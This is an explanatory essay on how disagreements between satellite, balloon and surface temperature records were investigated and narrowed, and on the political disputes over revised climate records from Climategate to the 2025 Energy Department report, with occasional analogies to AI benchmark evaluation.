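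The two factors came from different choices about which data to trust. UAH left out short overlaps and used measurements over both land and ocean. RSS used all 12 overlaps but only over the oceans, where errors in the time-of-day correction are small. Neither factor fits all the data. RSS's factor leaves the NOAA-6 and NOAA-9 readings drifting apart by 0.04 degrees a year. UAH's factor removes nearly all of that drift but makes NOAA-9's readings drift further from those of the satellites whose overlaps UAH had left out.

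In 2003 each team tried the other's values. When RSS put UAH's NOAA-9 factor into its own ocean calculation and changed nothing else, the trend fell by 0.073 degrees per decade. When UAH used RSS's factors, its trend rose by 0.05. Swapping the time-of-day corrections changed RSS's global mid-troposphere trend by only 0.006. These swaps showed that most of a 0.09-degree gap came from the NOAA-9 factor, but they could not show which team's value was right.

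#### A test with weather balloons

In a 2012 paper, Stephen Po-Chedley and Qiang Fu of the University of Washington used balloon temperatures as an outside reference. Balloon thermometers have their own errors, but there is no reason for those errors to follow the temperature of a plate inside a satellite. They subtracted the balloon temperatures from each team's mid-troposphere record for the NOAA-9 months and checked whether the difference followed the plate's temperature.

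Po-Chedley and Fu compared the satellite records with five balloon datasets. UAH's differences from each dataset were significantly related to the temperature of the warm calibration target on the NOAA-9 satellite, but RSS's and STAR's were not. Po-Chedley and Fu estimated that the factor UAH used to correct for the target's temperature was too high by 0.051, with a 95% range of ±0.031. By their calculation, correcting it would raise UAH's trend for 1979 to 2009 from 0.038 to 0.080 degrees per decade, the same as RSS's.

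Christy and Spencer replied in May 2012, complaining that nobody had consulted them about how their method worked. Po-Chedley's thesis reprints the reply in full. Its main objections were these:

- When they put the lower factor into their own code, the trend rose by 0.022 degrees per decade, not 0.042. Even a factor of zero added no more than 0.037.
- They repeated the test with American balloons that had kept the same instruments throughout, and the plate temperature explained less than 4% of the variation.
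- A lower factor made NOAA-9 agree less well with the other satellites in UAH's record.
- UAH used the same factors for the lower troposphere, where its trend already matched RSS's (0.137 and 0.134). A correction would drive those two apart.

Po-Chedley conceded that 0.042 might be too large, since another way of measuring NOAA-9's drift gave a result close to UAH's 0.022. He answered the balloon test by drawing random subsets of stations from one of his datasets. The effect became statistically significant only with about 35 or more stations, and the American set probably had 31. He also said he had meant UAH to recalculate all of its factors, perhaps with more overlaps, rather than change one by hand.

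UAH's rerun gives the better estimate of the effect's size because it used the real code, although it held the other factors fixed. At 0.022, the correction closes about half of the gap with RSS rather than all of it. The five balloon datasets are also weaker support than five independent ones would be, since two use the same stations and one draws partly on satellite data. Still, UAH's test with fewer balloons doesn't refute the result, and its argument from the matching lower-troposphere trends is poor. In the same reply, Christy and Spencer say that the trends match because differences between the datasets happen to cancel, with RSS too warm in the 1990s and too cool after about 2002. If so, the match can't show that UAH's factor is right.

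### The teams' choices side by side

After all these corrections, the records still disagreed most in the tropics. The last row of this table gives the full-troposphere trend between 30°S and 30°N for 1979 to 2009, in degrees per decade.

| Choice | UAH | RSS | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the time-of-day correction | The satellites' own measurements | A climate model | RSS's correction, scaled to about 90% |
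| Overlaps | Mainly long ones, in a single chain | All | Similar to RSS |
| Data for the plate factors | Land and ocean | Ocean only | Ocean only, after recalibrating the raw data |
| Tropical trend | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.190 |

STAR's recalibration, which starts with NOAA-10, compares readings taken when two satellites pass over the same spot at the same time. Both should record the same temperature, so any difference comes from the instruments. These overpasses happen near the poles, and STAR applies the resulting calibration to the whole globe.

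Christy and Spencer pointed out that STAR's record is not fully independent of RSS's because it uses RSS's time-of-day correction. If that correction is wrong, both records are wrong in the same direction. Similarly, a benchmark score that one company copies from another is not independent evidence.

A fourth team, at the University of Maryland, built a mid-troposphere record using a more physically based method and merged the satellite data very differently. The Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) summary *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved* lists its trend as 0.24 degrees per decade, compared with 0.12 for UAH and 0.19 for RSS. The UAH and RSS figures are for the lower troposphere, so the list may overstate how much the teams disagree. The Maryland team later revised its record.

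Statistical error bars did not cover disagreements this large. Mears and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty of RSS's first trend at less than ±0.03 degrees per decade, about a third of the gap between that trend and UAH's. They stressed that this figure excluded errors in the time-of-day correction and undetected instrument drift. An error bar on a benchmark score likewise excludes the effect of using a different scaffold.

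The records diverged in sudden jumps rather than steadily. In a talk with the same title as his thesis, *Reconciling Tropospheric Temperature Trends from the Microwave Sounding Unit*, Po-Chedley looked for these jumps in the difference between RSS's and UAH's tropical records. Removing several of them cut the difference in trend from 0.064 to 0.003 degrees per decade. Removing the largest jumps from any series shrinks its trend somewhat, so this doesn't prove that each jump was an error, but it gave the teams a short list of dates to investigate.

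Thorne, Parker, Christy of UAH and Mears of RSS (2005) showed how the choices made in building a record can bias its trend. When competent teams make different choices that all seem defensible, their results differ, and climate scientists call this spread structural uncertainty. For years they treated the difference between the two NOAA-9 factors as structural uncertainty, because nobody could show that either factor was wrong. Po-Chedley and Fu's balloon test then gave them a reason to prefer one.

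## How was the satellite temperature disagreement narrowed?

Each fault that researchers found in the satellite records changed at least one group's trend, but a corrected record could still contain undiscovered errors. To judge the records, researchers needed measurements with different weaknesses.

In 1995 the satellite and weather balloon records seemed to agree. According to Thorne and colleagues, the IPCC that year put the trend in the troposphere since 1979 at −0.06 degrees Celsius per decade from satellites and −0.07 from balloons, and described some of the known errors in the satellite data as minimal. Part of this slight cooling was real. Removing the effects of volcanic eruptions and of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, left a warming trend. But researchers later found false cooling in both records, so their close match had been poor evidence that either was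 right.

### More teams and better balloon data

In the late 1990s a second group calculated trends from the raw satellite data and found much more warming than UAH had. It did not keep its record up to date, which limited its use. RSS did update its record after 2003, which let other researchers see how much their results depended on which record they used. When a team led by Benjamin Santer looked for the pattern of warming that greenhouse gases should cause, it found the pattern in RSS's data but not in UAH's.

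Weather balloon data could not resolve the disagreement at first, because the balloon record had worse problems than the satellite record. Weather services launch balloons for forecasting, and have often changed thermometers without recording when. They rarely flew the old and new thermometers together, so most changes have no overlapping measurements from which to estimate a correction. Each station also has its own history of changes, so it needs its own corrections.

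Comparing day and night balloon flights gave one clue to the errors. Daytime readings had cooled relative to night-time ones worldwide, most of all in the tropics. Sunlight heats a balloon's thermometer, so better shielding or a stronger correction for sunlight makes later daytime readings cooler even if the air has not changed.

Several teams tried to remove such errors, a process climate scientists call homogenisation. For the British HadAT dataset, researchers compared each of the 676 stations with suitable neighbours. A team in Vienna compared stations with a reanalysis, a computer model's reconstruction of past weather from many kinds of observation. The methods did not agree well at first. Seidel (2010) describes a workshop in 2000 where several groups worked on the same test cases, and their proposed corrections for Darwin, Australia, show how hard the task was.

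Researchers later automated HadAT's method and tested how well it removed errors. They concluded that HadAT quite likely showed too little warming, particularly in the tropics. Newer balloon datasets showed more warming there at most heights, which removed the apparent conflict with climate models.

Readers have reason to be suspicious of this result, because the teams knew which answer the models predicted, and people tend to stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expect. Evidence that did not depend on thermometers was therefore especially useful.

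### Winds, water vapour and the physics of the tropics

Weather services track a balloon's position to measure the wind, and a new thermometer does not affect that. The wind also carries information about temperature. Away from the equator, the west-to-east wind *u* changes with height according to how fast the temperature *T* changes from south to north:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \ln p} = \frac{R}{f}\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}$$

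Here *p* is the air pressure, *y* is the distance north, *R* is the gas constant for air, and *f* depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. If the upper air in the tropics warms more than the air nearer the poles, the temperature contrast grows and westerly winds strengthen more with height. Robert Allen and Steven Sherwood used this relationship to infer substantial warming in the tropical upper troposphere. Wind errors are easier to spot and correct than temperature errors. However, the method gives only temperature differences between latitudes, so converting them to actual temperatures requires a reliable temperature from somewhere. It also fails near the equator, where *f* falls to zero.

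Water vapour offered another check, because air can hold about 7% more of it per degree of warming. Mears and others compared changes in temperature and water vapour in observations, reanalyses and climate models. They judged the satellite temperature trends reasonable, but not the reanalysis trends.

There is also a physical reason to expect the tropical air aloft to warm more than the surface. Moist air rises from the warm ocean, and its vapour releases heat when it condenses high up. Warmer surface air carries more vapour and so releases more heat aloft. Spencer (2026), of UAH, uses the same transport of heat to explain why UAH's temperature for the lower troposphere rose by 0.14 degrees between April and May 2026 while a surface record fell by 0.04. He thinks a burst of rising air probably cooled the surface and warmed the air above.

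Santer and others tested this expectation over two timescales, using data for 1979 to 1999. Month-to-month swings in tropical temperature were larger aloft than at the surface in every model and every observational record. Over the two decades, the models also showed more warming aloft, but RSS's was the only observational record that did.

Hidden instrument errors would produce this pattern. A slow drift, or a small jump where two satellites' records join, can greatly change a 20-year trend while hardly affecting the monthly swings. It is also possible that every model lacks a physical process that acts only over decades, but that explanation requires much more to be wrong.

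The argument is partly circular if the aim is to test the models, because it uses their physics to decide which data to believe. The wind evidence helps because it points to warming aloft without assuming the models are right about it.

### What did the expert assessments conclude?

In 2000 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that the surface really was warming relative to the troposphere. The IPCC agreed in 2001, but acknowledged that all the measuring systems had significant errors that changed over time. The finding was puzzling because models predicted that the troposphere would warm too, and in the tropics more than the surface. The panel had only one regularly updated satellite record, so it could not tell how much another team's choices would have changed the trend.

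The US Climate Change Science Program published its own assessment in 2006, after several years of work. Many of the main participants in the dispute wrote it together. Christy of UAH wrote a chapter with Sherwood, who had publicly disputed UAH's defence of its record the year before. Santer and Thorne wrote another with a colleague.

The 2006 assessment found no evidence of a discrepancy between global surface and tropospheric trends, reversing the main finding of the 2000 report. In the six years between the two reports, RSS had published its record, Fu had removed the stratosphere's influence, and UAH had corrected its time-of-day error. Results for the tropics remained unclear. The assessment named errors in the observations as the most likely explanation for the discrepancy there, but could not show which record was at fault. In 2007, the IPCC similarly wrote that it was difficult to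 defend a judgment about which estimate was closest to the truth.

The assessment also seems to have improved the data. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who served on the committee that reviewed it, recalls that the committee first responded by telling the authors to work harder on the differences between the two main satellite records. They did, and an error was found in one of the records. Curry had criticised how scientists on both sides treated uncertainty, so she had no obvious reason to overstate what the assessment achieved.

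### Did the models and the observations really conflict?

In 2007 David Douglass and colleagues, including Christy, argued that the models' trends for the tropics were substantially inconsistent with observations. Their test compared the observed trend with the models' average trend and used the standard error of that average as the margin. The error in this method is easy to make in other fields too.

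Suppose *N* models produce trends with a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error of their average is *σ*/√*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows. It measures how precisely the researchers know the average, but a single model's trend can be far from that average even when the standard error is small.

The same thing happens with heights. If the heights of 10,000 men have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the standard error of their average is 0.07 centimetres. A man 2 centimetres taller than average is more than 28 standard errors from it, though his height is not unusual.

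The real climate is comparable to one man or one model run, because it followed only one of the many courses it could have taken. Assume that the models are right, so that the observed trend comes from the same bell-shaped distribution as theirs. The gap between it and their average then has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 + 1/*N*). A test that rejects anything more than two standard errors from the average will reject this perfectly typical trend with probability

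$$P\!\left(|Z| > \frac{2}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. A sound test would do so about 5% of the time.

| Number of models | Chance of rejecting a typical member |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 100 | 84% |

With enough climate models, the test rejects almost everything, including most of the models themselves. An evaluator would make the same mistake by averaging an AI model's scores over 20 scaffolds and then calling a score from another scaffold faulty because it was more than two standard errors from the average.

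A better test divides the gap by the combined uncertainty of both sides:

$$d = \frac{b_{\text{observed}} - \bar{b}_{\text{models}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/N + s^2}}$$

The *b* terms are the observed trend and the models' average trend. The new term *s* is the uncertainty of the observed trend. It includes the chance timing of El Niño events and should also include measurement errors. It does not shrink when researchers add more models.

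In an example with 20 models, the average trend is 0.20 degrees per decade, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the observed trend is 0.10. The first test puts the observation 4.5 standard errors from the average, which looks like a decisive conflict. If *s* is also 0.10, the second test gives a distance of only about 1, which is unremarkable.

In 2008, Santer and colleagues corrected this and other flaws and used newer observational data. They did not find the claimed inconsistency, and Thorne and colleagues regard it as refuted. But the 2008 result does not show that the models were accurate. In the example above, even an observed trend of zero would be only about 2 standard errors from the models' average, so the corrected test could barely distinguish the predicted warming from no warming. Curry similarly warned against treating a lack of disagreement as grounds for high confidence in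 the models.

A longer record has since made the comparison more informative. *Tropospheric Temperature* (Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues, 2023) reports that models tend to show more warming since 1979 than satellites do, especially in the tropics. It suggests several reasons: some models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, some used faulty figures for smoke from burning vegetation, natural variations have slowed the real warming, and the satellite records may still contain errors. Douglass and colleagues were wrong to claim that their test had shown a conflict, but the models of the following decade did warm too fast on average.

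### The latest versions

All three main satellite teams have revised their methods since the 2012 dispute over NOAA-9. RSS described its version 4 in 2016 and UAH its version 6 in 2017. STAR, the NOAA team, followed with version 5 in 2023.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the overlap between NOAA-14, the last satellite with the original instrument, and NOAA-15, the first with the improved one. NOAA-14 shows more warming than NOAA-15 over the same years. Subtracting a constant offset can't fix this, because the difference between their readings changes over time. A team that relies more on NOAA-14 gets a higher long-term trend.

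STAR's version 5 treats the newer instruments as the reference and adjusts the older ones to match. This lowered STAR's 1979–2021 trend for the full troposphere from 0.23 to 0.14 degrees per decade. One team using largely the same measurements changed its estimate by 0.09, about as much as the original gap between UAH and RSS.

The rival teams now report their trends together. Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Climate in 2024*, include authors from UAH, RSS and NOAA as well as Leopold Haimberger, who produces two of the balloon datasets. They give these trends for 1979 to 2024, in degrees per decade:

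| Dataset | Type | Lower troposphere, globe | Full troposphere, tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAH 6.1 | Satellite | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| RSS 4.0 | Satellite | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| NOAA STAR 5.0 | Satellite | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| RATPAC | Balloon | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| RAOBCORE | Balloon | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| RICH | Balloon | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ERA5 | Reanalysis | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| JRA-3Q | Reanalysis | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| MERRA-2 | Reanalysis | 0.21 | 0.21 |

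STAR's global series starts in 1981 and MERRA-2 in 1980. UAH and STAR also sample slightly different heights in the lower troposphere, which lowers their trends by about 0.01.

UAH's trend had reached 0.16 °C per decade by May 2026, according to Spencer. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) gives a surface trend of 0.205 °C per decade in two leading datasets. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) finds that the satellite records diverge widely after the early 2000s. RSS shows warming about as fast as the surface, while UAH and NOAA show considerably slower warming.

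### How much disagreement remains?

All nine datasets now show clear warming and rank 2024 as the warmest year in the lower troposphere. The satellite data no longer support the argument, which many people made in the 1990s, that the troposphere has not warmed.

The teams still disagree about how fast the atmosphere has warmed. RSS's global trend is about 50% larger than UAH's. Over 46 years, that amounts to roughly 1.1 degrees of warming, compared with 0.7 for UAH.

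The gap also narrowed and then widened again. After UAH's 2005 correction, RSS's lower-troposphere trend was 0.067 higher than UAH's, and by 2012 the two trends were almost identical. Then both teams released new versions, and the difference is now 0.08. These figures cover different periods, but they show that the 2012 agreement was weak evidence that the disagreement had been resolved.

In the tropics, the full-troposphere trends of the three satellite teams used to span about 0.11 degrees per decade and now span 0.06. The order has changed as well. STAR had the highest trend of the three for 1979 to 2009 and now has the lowest. (The older figures cover a wider band around the equator, so the comparison is rough.)

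#### The case for UAH's lower figure

The UAH team has mainly defended its record with balloon data. Christy and Norris found that the UAH record matched data from American-run balloons better than the RSS record did, and later reported the same for Australian balloons. Two other groups independently reached similar conclusions, one using reanalyses instead of balloons. The balloon data in most of these comparisons probably still contained false cooling (see section 5).

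UAH still leaves out data it distrusts. In version 6.1, it dropped the satellite NOAA-19 from 2021 onward. UAH (2024) reports that this lowered the trend from 0.16 to 0.15 and left the ranking of the warmest years unchanged. Leaving out a faulty satellite improves a record, but the choice of which satellites to trust also affects the trend.

The best support for UAH today probably comes from STAR, which used a different method and found almost the same global trend. The balloon data support UAH less than they used to. All three balloon datasets in the table show faster warming than UAH, and RATPAC shows slightly faster warming than RSS. This does not prove UAH wrong, because balloons cover the oceans and the southern hemisphere poorly.

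UAH (2025) reports a trend of 0.156 ± 0.03. That range excludes both RSS's 0.23 and the nine datasets' median of 0.20. Adding 0.01 for the difference in heights would still leave the median just outside the range. Either UAH's margin of error is too narrow, or most of the other datasets overstate the warming.

The median is a reasonable central estimate, but the nine datasets are not all independent. The reanalyses use satellite and balloon data, and RAOBCORE and RICH come from the same team. The evidence favours a trend near 0.2 but does not rule out UAH's figure.

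### Three lessons

One of three lessons that Thorne and colleagues draw from the dispute is that a single dataset can't reveal its own structural uncertainty, however good the team behind it. UAH revised its record several times in the 1990s, but the revisions could not show what a team with different methods would have found. Similarly, repeated runs of an AI benchmark in one laboratory's setup can't show what a different setup would have produced.

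Errors also affect both sides of a comparison. Douglass and colleagues gave the models' average a very small margin of error, and so found a conflict that their data could not support. Researchers became more confident that models and observations were compatible once they acknowledged how uncertain both were. Two laboratories comparing scores likewise need to account for the uncertainty in both.

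The last is that routine measurements need to be checked against reference measurements. Scientists had to build the climate record out of weather observations because no system designed to monitor the climate existed. Seidel describes a planned remedy, the GCOS Reference Upper-Air Network, whose carefully calibrated balloon measurements would give analysts a trustworthy check on satellites and ordinary balloons. Such a network can expose new drifts as they happen, but it can't supply reference measurements for the NOAA-9 and NOAA-10 readings from the winter of 1986–87.

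## What happened to public trust when temperature records were revised?

While the satellite teams argued over their corrections in scientific journals, politicians were citing their results. The 1990 paper by Spencer and Christy alone led to many political hearings, according to Thorne and colleagues. Surface temperature records, taken from thermometers on land and at sea, also came under political attack.

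Critics of a revised record can claim that the result is wrong, that the scientists broke their own rules, or that outsiders can't check the work. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team can get the trend right or wrong whether or not it followed its rules. In the climate disputes, people often treated evidence for one claim as proof of another.

### The satellite record in Congress

*John Christy CV 2021* (Christy, 2021) lists four appearances by Christy before congressional committees between May 2015 and March 2017. At one of them, in February 2016, he showed the House Science Committee a chart comparing mid-troposphere temperatures since 1979 in the average of 102 climate models with the averages of three satellite records and four balloon records. *Testimony of John R. Christy* (Christy, 2016) states that the models had warmed about 2.5 times as fast as the observations globally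 and about three times as fast in the tropics. He concluded that the theory behind the models could not even reproduce the past climate, and objected to using them to make policy. His March 2017 testimony also focused on the mid-troposphere (Christy, 2017).

The models did show faster warming on average, but faulty theory is only one of several possible causes (see section 6). The chart also left out the spread between models, so the committee could not see how unusual the observed trend was. Christy was highly confident because the satellites and balloons agreed, but some of the balloon records probably still contained false cooling.

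Christy also replied to a video in which scientists brought up UAH's past errors. He correctly said that the errors from orbital decay and the faulty time-of-day correction had affected the lower-troposphere record, not the mid-troposphere record his chart used, and that UAH had fixed both errors long before. But the dispute over the satellite NOAA-9 did concern the mid-troposphere record.

Outsiders could check the chart because it used well-known datasets, but nobody had to check it before the committee saw it. Committees also choose their witnesses. The March 2017 hearing had only four, so Science Feedback's *Scientists reactions to the US House Science Committee hearing on climate science* gathered comments from other scientists afterwards.

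### The emails of 2009

In November 2009 someone copied more than 1,000 emails from a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit (CRU) and published them online. The unit produces CRUTEM, a widely used record of temperatures over land. Critics said the emails, published shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, showed that scientists had manipulated their data.

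The university commissioned a review under Sir Muir Russell. To test the accusation, Russell, Boulton and colleagues built their own temperature record, described in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (2010). They downloaded station data from public archives and wrote the code in less than two days, without any information from CRU. Their curves closely matched CRU's, whether they used adjusted or unadjusted data. CRU had adjusted data from only 298 of the 4,138 stations in the latest version of its record, or about 7%.

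The test showed that CRU's adjustments had not created the warming trend. Both records relied on many of the same thermometers, and any fault in those would affect both, so the test did not show whether the trend itself was correct, and Russell and colleagues made no claim about that.

They did criticise CRU's secrecy. CRU had listed the stations behind its 1986 record but not the roughly 1,000 it added later. The university logged a formal request for the data and the station list in January 2007. It refused at first, saying the raw data were already public, but released the list that October after an appeal.

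Raw data alone were not enough to reproduce CRU's record exactly, because archives use different names and numbers for the same station. Even with CRU's list of stations, Russell and colleagues could match only 90% of them to the main public archive. CRU's director, Phil Jones, had written in 2005 that if his critics ever heard of Britain's new Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone".

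The best-known email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring records, which suggest falling temperatures after 1960, when thermometers show warming. For the cover of a 1999 report by the World Meteorological Organization, Jones cut off one such series at 1960 and added thermometer data. Russell and colleagues called the figure misleading because it did not make this clear, though they did not object in principle to cutting off a series or joining two kinds of data.

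The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was more forgiving of Jones. *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) describes his refusals as common practice, since climate scientists did not normally publish raw data and code with their papers. The committee sympathised with his frustration at requests from people he believed only wanted to undermine his work. But it wrote that publishing the data and code would have avoided many of the problems, and that the university bore much of the responsibility for handling the requests. The Deputy Information Commissioner had indicated that someone might have broken the Freedom of Information Act, but it was too late to prosecute.

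The inquiries did not satisfy opponents. Montford argues in *Climategate Inquiries* that the inquiries were hurried, that the panels lacked balance, and that CRU had helped choose which papers one panel would examine. These objections matter less for Russell's temperature test, because anyone could repeat it. The Independent Climate Change Email Review published example code for it in October 2010.

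Public trust fell in the United States after the release of the Climategate emails. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the release. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010. Trust in scientists also fell, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. The surveys can't separate the effect of the emails from that of other events in those months, including a deep recession.

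### NOAA's revision of 2015

In 2013 the IPCC reported that surface warming had slowed between 1998 and 2012, and many people called this a "hiatus". Of 114 model runs, 111 showed more warming over those years than the leading British record did. In June 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA published a revised record in the journal *Science* in which most of the slowdown disappeared. These are the old and new trends, in degrees per decade:

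| Period | Globe, old | Globe, new | Ocean, old | Ocean, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–2014 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 1950–1999 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.079 | 0.091 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.075 |
| 2000–2014 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.036 | 0.099 |

The revision hardly changed the long-term trend but more than doubled the trend for 1998–2012. Nearly all of that increase came from the ocean. Over land, the trend for those years rose only from 0.112 to 0.117.

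The ocean data needed correcting because buoys had replaced ships as the main source. Modern ships, most of which measure water drawn in to cool the engine, give readings about 0.12 degrees warmer than buoys. Ships made 80% of the measurements in 1990, and buoys made 80% in 2015. Averaging the uncorrected readings would have produced a false cooling of about 0.07 degrees (0.12 × 0.6) over those 25 years. NOAA also extended its corrections for ship readings, which had previously stopped in 1941, to the present.

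NOAA added 0.12 degrees to the buoy readings, and critics asked why it had adjusted the better data to match the worse. The choice does not affect the trend, because lowering the ship readings by the same amount instead would only shift the whole record down by 0.12 degrees.

#### Was the new ocean record right?

Christy raised a more serious question in his 2016 testimony. NOAA had used night-time air temperatures to correct the ship readings, then used the ship readings to correct the buoy readings, so an error in the air temperatures could have spread through the whole record. He said NOAA had been unable to provide the separate ship, buoy and air temperature records that the committee had requested.

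The request was reasonable, because a record from one type of instrument can't contain errors caused by mixing types. The following January, an outside team published such a comparison in *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2017). They used one record from buoys alone, others from satellites, and three from Argo floats, which drift through the ocean and measure temperature at different depths.

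For 1997 to 2015, the old NOAA version showed ocean warming of 0.07 degrees per decade and the new one 0.12. The buoy and satellite records both agreed with the new version and showed significantly more warming than the old one. Two of the three Argo records also suggested that the old version was too cool, and the third was inconclusive.

Some of these checks are more independent than others. NOAA's new version relies heavily on buoys, so the buoy comparison tests its method but uses much of the same data. The satellite comparison is a better test because NOAA did not use satellite data. The main satellite record was not fully independent of the buoys either, but it closely matched a fully independent satellite record up to the end of 2011.

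The comparison also gave outside support for the version of the ocean record that NOAA published. NOAA had produced 1,000 versions with different processing choices, and most showed less warming than the published one, so a critic could have suspected it of choosing a warm version. The buoy-only record was also near the top of the range, with only 16 of the 1,000 versions showing more warming.

Evidence supported NOAA's ocean measurements, but it did not settle whether warming had slowed. Karl and colleagues wrote that their central estimate of the warming rate for the early 21st century was at least as great as that for the late 20th. But their 90% range for 2000 to 2014 ran from about 0.05 to 0.18 degrees per decade, so warming could have been half as fast as before or much faster. A White House science adviser who read a draft had suggested the more cautious claim that any slowdown was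 much smaller than people had thought.

In 2016 a team led by John Fyfe concluded that the slowdown was real. Reason (2017) finds it puzzling that Hausfather and colleagues did not cite this work. But Hausfather's team mainly tested the ocean data, while Fyfe's mainly examined how fast the world had warmed, using NOAA's new data among other datasets.

#### The subpoena and the archiving complaint

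In October 2015 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed NOAA's internal communications about the paper. NOAA had already published the data but resisted handing over scientists' emails. At a budget hearing the following May, Smith questioned NOAA's head about the paper's integrity, as FYI's *House Committee Chairman and NOAA Administrator Spar on Climate Change Study* (2016) reports.

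The dispute resumed in February 2017, when John Bates, a retired scientist who had been responsible for NOAA's climate archive, published a complaint on Judith Curry's blog. Bates (2017) called Karl's paper the most serious example of a scientist failing to archive or document an important climate dataset, and accused Karl of keeping a "thumb on the scale" to exaggerate recent warming.

The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, used Bates's criticisms to claim that the paper had overstated climate change. The House committee responded on Twitter, "Now we know what they were hiding", according to Discover's *Researchers Lambast Daily Mail's Climate Change Article*. But Bates told Inside Science that it was "not deep fraud or anything" and described a series of biases that seemed to lead in one direction.

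Each side defended its strongest point. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Much Ado About Nothing* stresses that Bates never disputed the paper's findings or alleged data manipulation. That is a fair account of his archiving complaint, but his phrase "thumb on the scale" also questions the result. In *Response to critiques*, Curry (2017) objects that scientists were defending NOAA's numbers as close enough to other records, when the issue was whether NOAA had followed its own rules. She was right that NOAA should follow its rules even if its trend is correct, though breaking them would not make the trend wrong.

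In September 2017, under President Trump, the Commerce Department asked MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, to investigate, according to the Department of Commerce's *MITRE Releases Report Examining NOAA Internal Policies and Karl Study* (2018). Baggeroer, Gagosian and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Scientific Integrity Policies and Procedures*, looked at NOAA's emails and records. They found no evidence that the authors had falsified data or that the White House had pressed them for a result. Their findings on procedure were mixed:

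- NOAA's internal review was inadequate. It had one reviewer and took five days, while NOAA papers that year averaged three reviewers and 31 days. Bates had approved this review himself, and the investigators found no sign that he had ever mentioned this in public.
- The authors sent the paper to *Science* one day before they had NOAA's written approval.
- The journal did not rush. It used five reviewers and took 149 days to accept the paper, compared with a typical review time of 109.
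- NOAA's new ocean data were ready for official release in January 2015, but Karl held them back until late May so that papers explaining the changes could come out. The investigators found his reasons sensible but thought an earlier release would have been reasonable too. A test version had been public since October 2014.
- The data behind the paper were public when it appeared, but NOAA did not finish archiving them formally until May 2016.

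Baggeroer and colleagues did not check whether the temperature trend was right, so their report can't replace the comparison with buoys and satellites. *Zeke Hausfather on Climate Science Archiving* describes Bates's complaint as essentially about technical details of archiving, particularly for the experimental land record. The revision had changed the land trend by only 0.005 degrees per decade for 1998 to 2012, so even if Bates was entirely right about the land data, they had little to do with the disappearance of the slowdown.

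### The Energy Department report of 2025

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by Christy, Spencer, Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. They argued that climate models exaggerate warming, including in the troposphere, and that carbon dioxide may do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited their work that month when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

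More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a joint reply of over 400 pages in September. They said the five authors had cited research selectively and misrepresented some of it. The five have some support on the troposphere, but a model error there is weak evidence about the damage from droughts, floods or heat, so their broader conclusions need separate evidence.

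The procedure was weaker than NOAA's had been in 2015. The energy secretary picked the five authors, who wrote the report without public meetings and published it without the outside peer review that a journal would require. Two environmental groups sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees. Outsiders could check the published argument, because the report cited its sources and the department invited comments. Some of the authors' correspondence has since become public. DeSmog's *John R. Christy* cites a May 2025 email about a draft, which Christy sent to Koonin and copied to the other three authors.

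### What did the reforms achieve?

After the 2009 emails, several groups tried to make temperature records easier to check. Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticised the existing records, set up Berkeley Earth to build a new one from scratch. Its funders included a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, who had also funded opponents of climate policy. The team used far more stations than earlier groups, applied a different statistical method, and published its data and code. Its results, released from 2011, closely matched the existing land records.

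The project persuaded Muller, who called himself a "converted skeptic" in 2012. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, had written in March 2011 that he would accept Berkeley Earth's result even if it proved him wrong. But when the first results came out that October, he rejected them, objecting to the methods and to their release before peer review.

Like Russell's test, Berkeley Earth's record used many of the same thermometers as the earlier records, so it was better evidence against biased processing than against faulty thermometers. In 2018 Baggeroer and colleagues showed its global record beside those of NOAA, NASA, Britain and Japan, and all five had a similar pattern.

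Other scientists created a public databank with records from more than 30,000 land stations, and Karl's team used it for the land part of its revision. Publishing data this way did not prevent the political dispute, but it helped scientists study the disagreement. Both Fyfe's team and Hausfather's downloaded the data from NOAA's 2015 paper, although their conclusions encouraged opposite sides of the dispute.

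#### Climate Data Records

NOAA had started its own reform before the emails. Its Climate Data Record programme, begun in 2004 and later led by Bates, rates datasets on six levels of maturity. Levels 1 and 2 are for research data. A dataset at level 3 or 4 has "initial operational capability", which means that it has passed a readiness review and that its code, documentation and data meet NOAA's requirements and are archived and open to the public. At levels 5 and 6, NOAA also updates the dataset as new measurements arrive.

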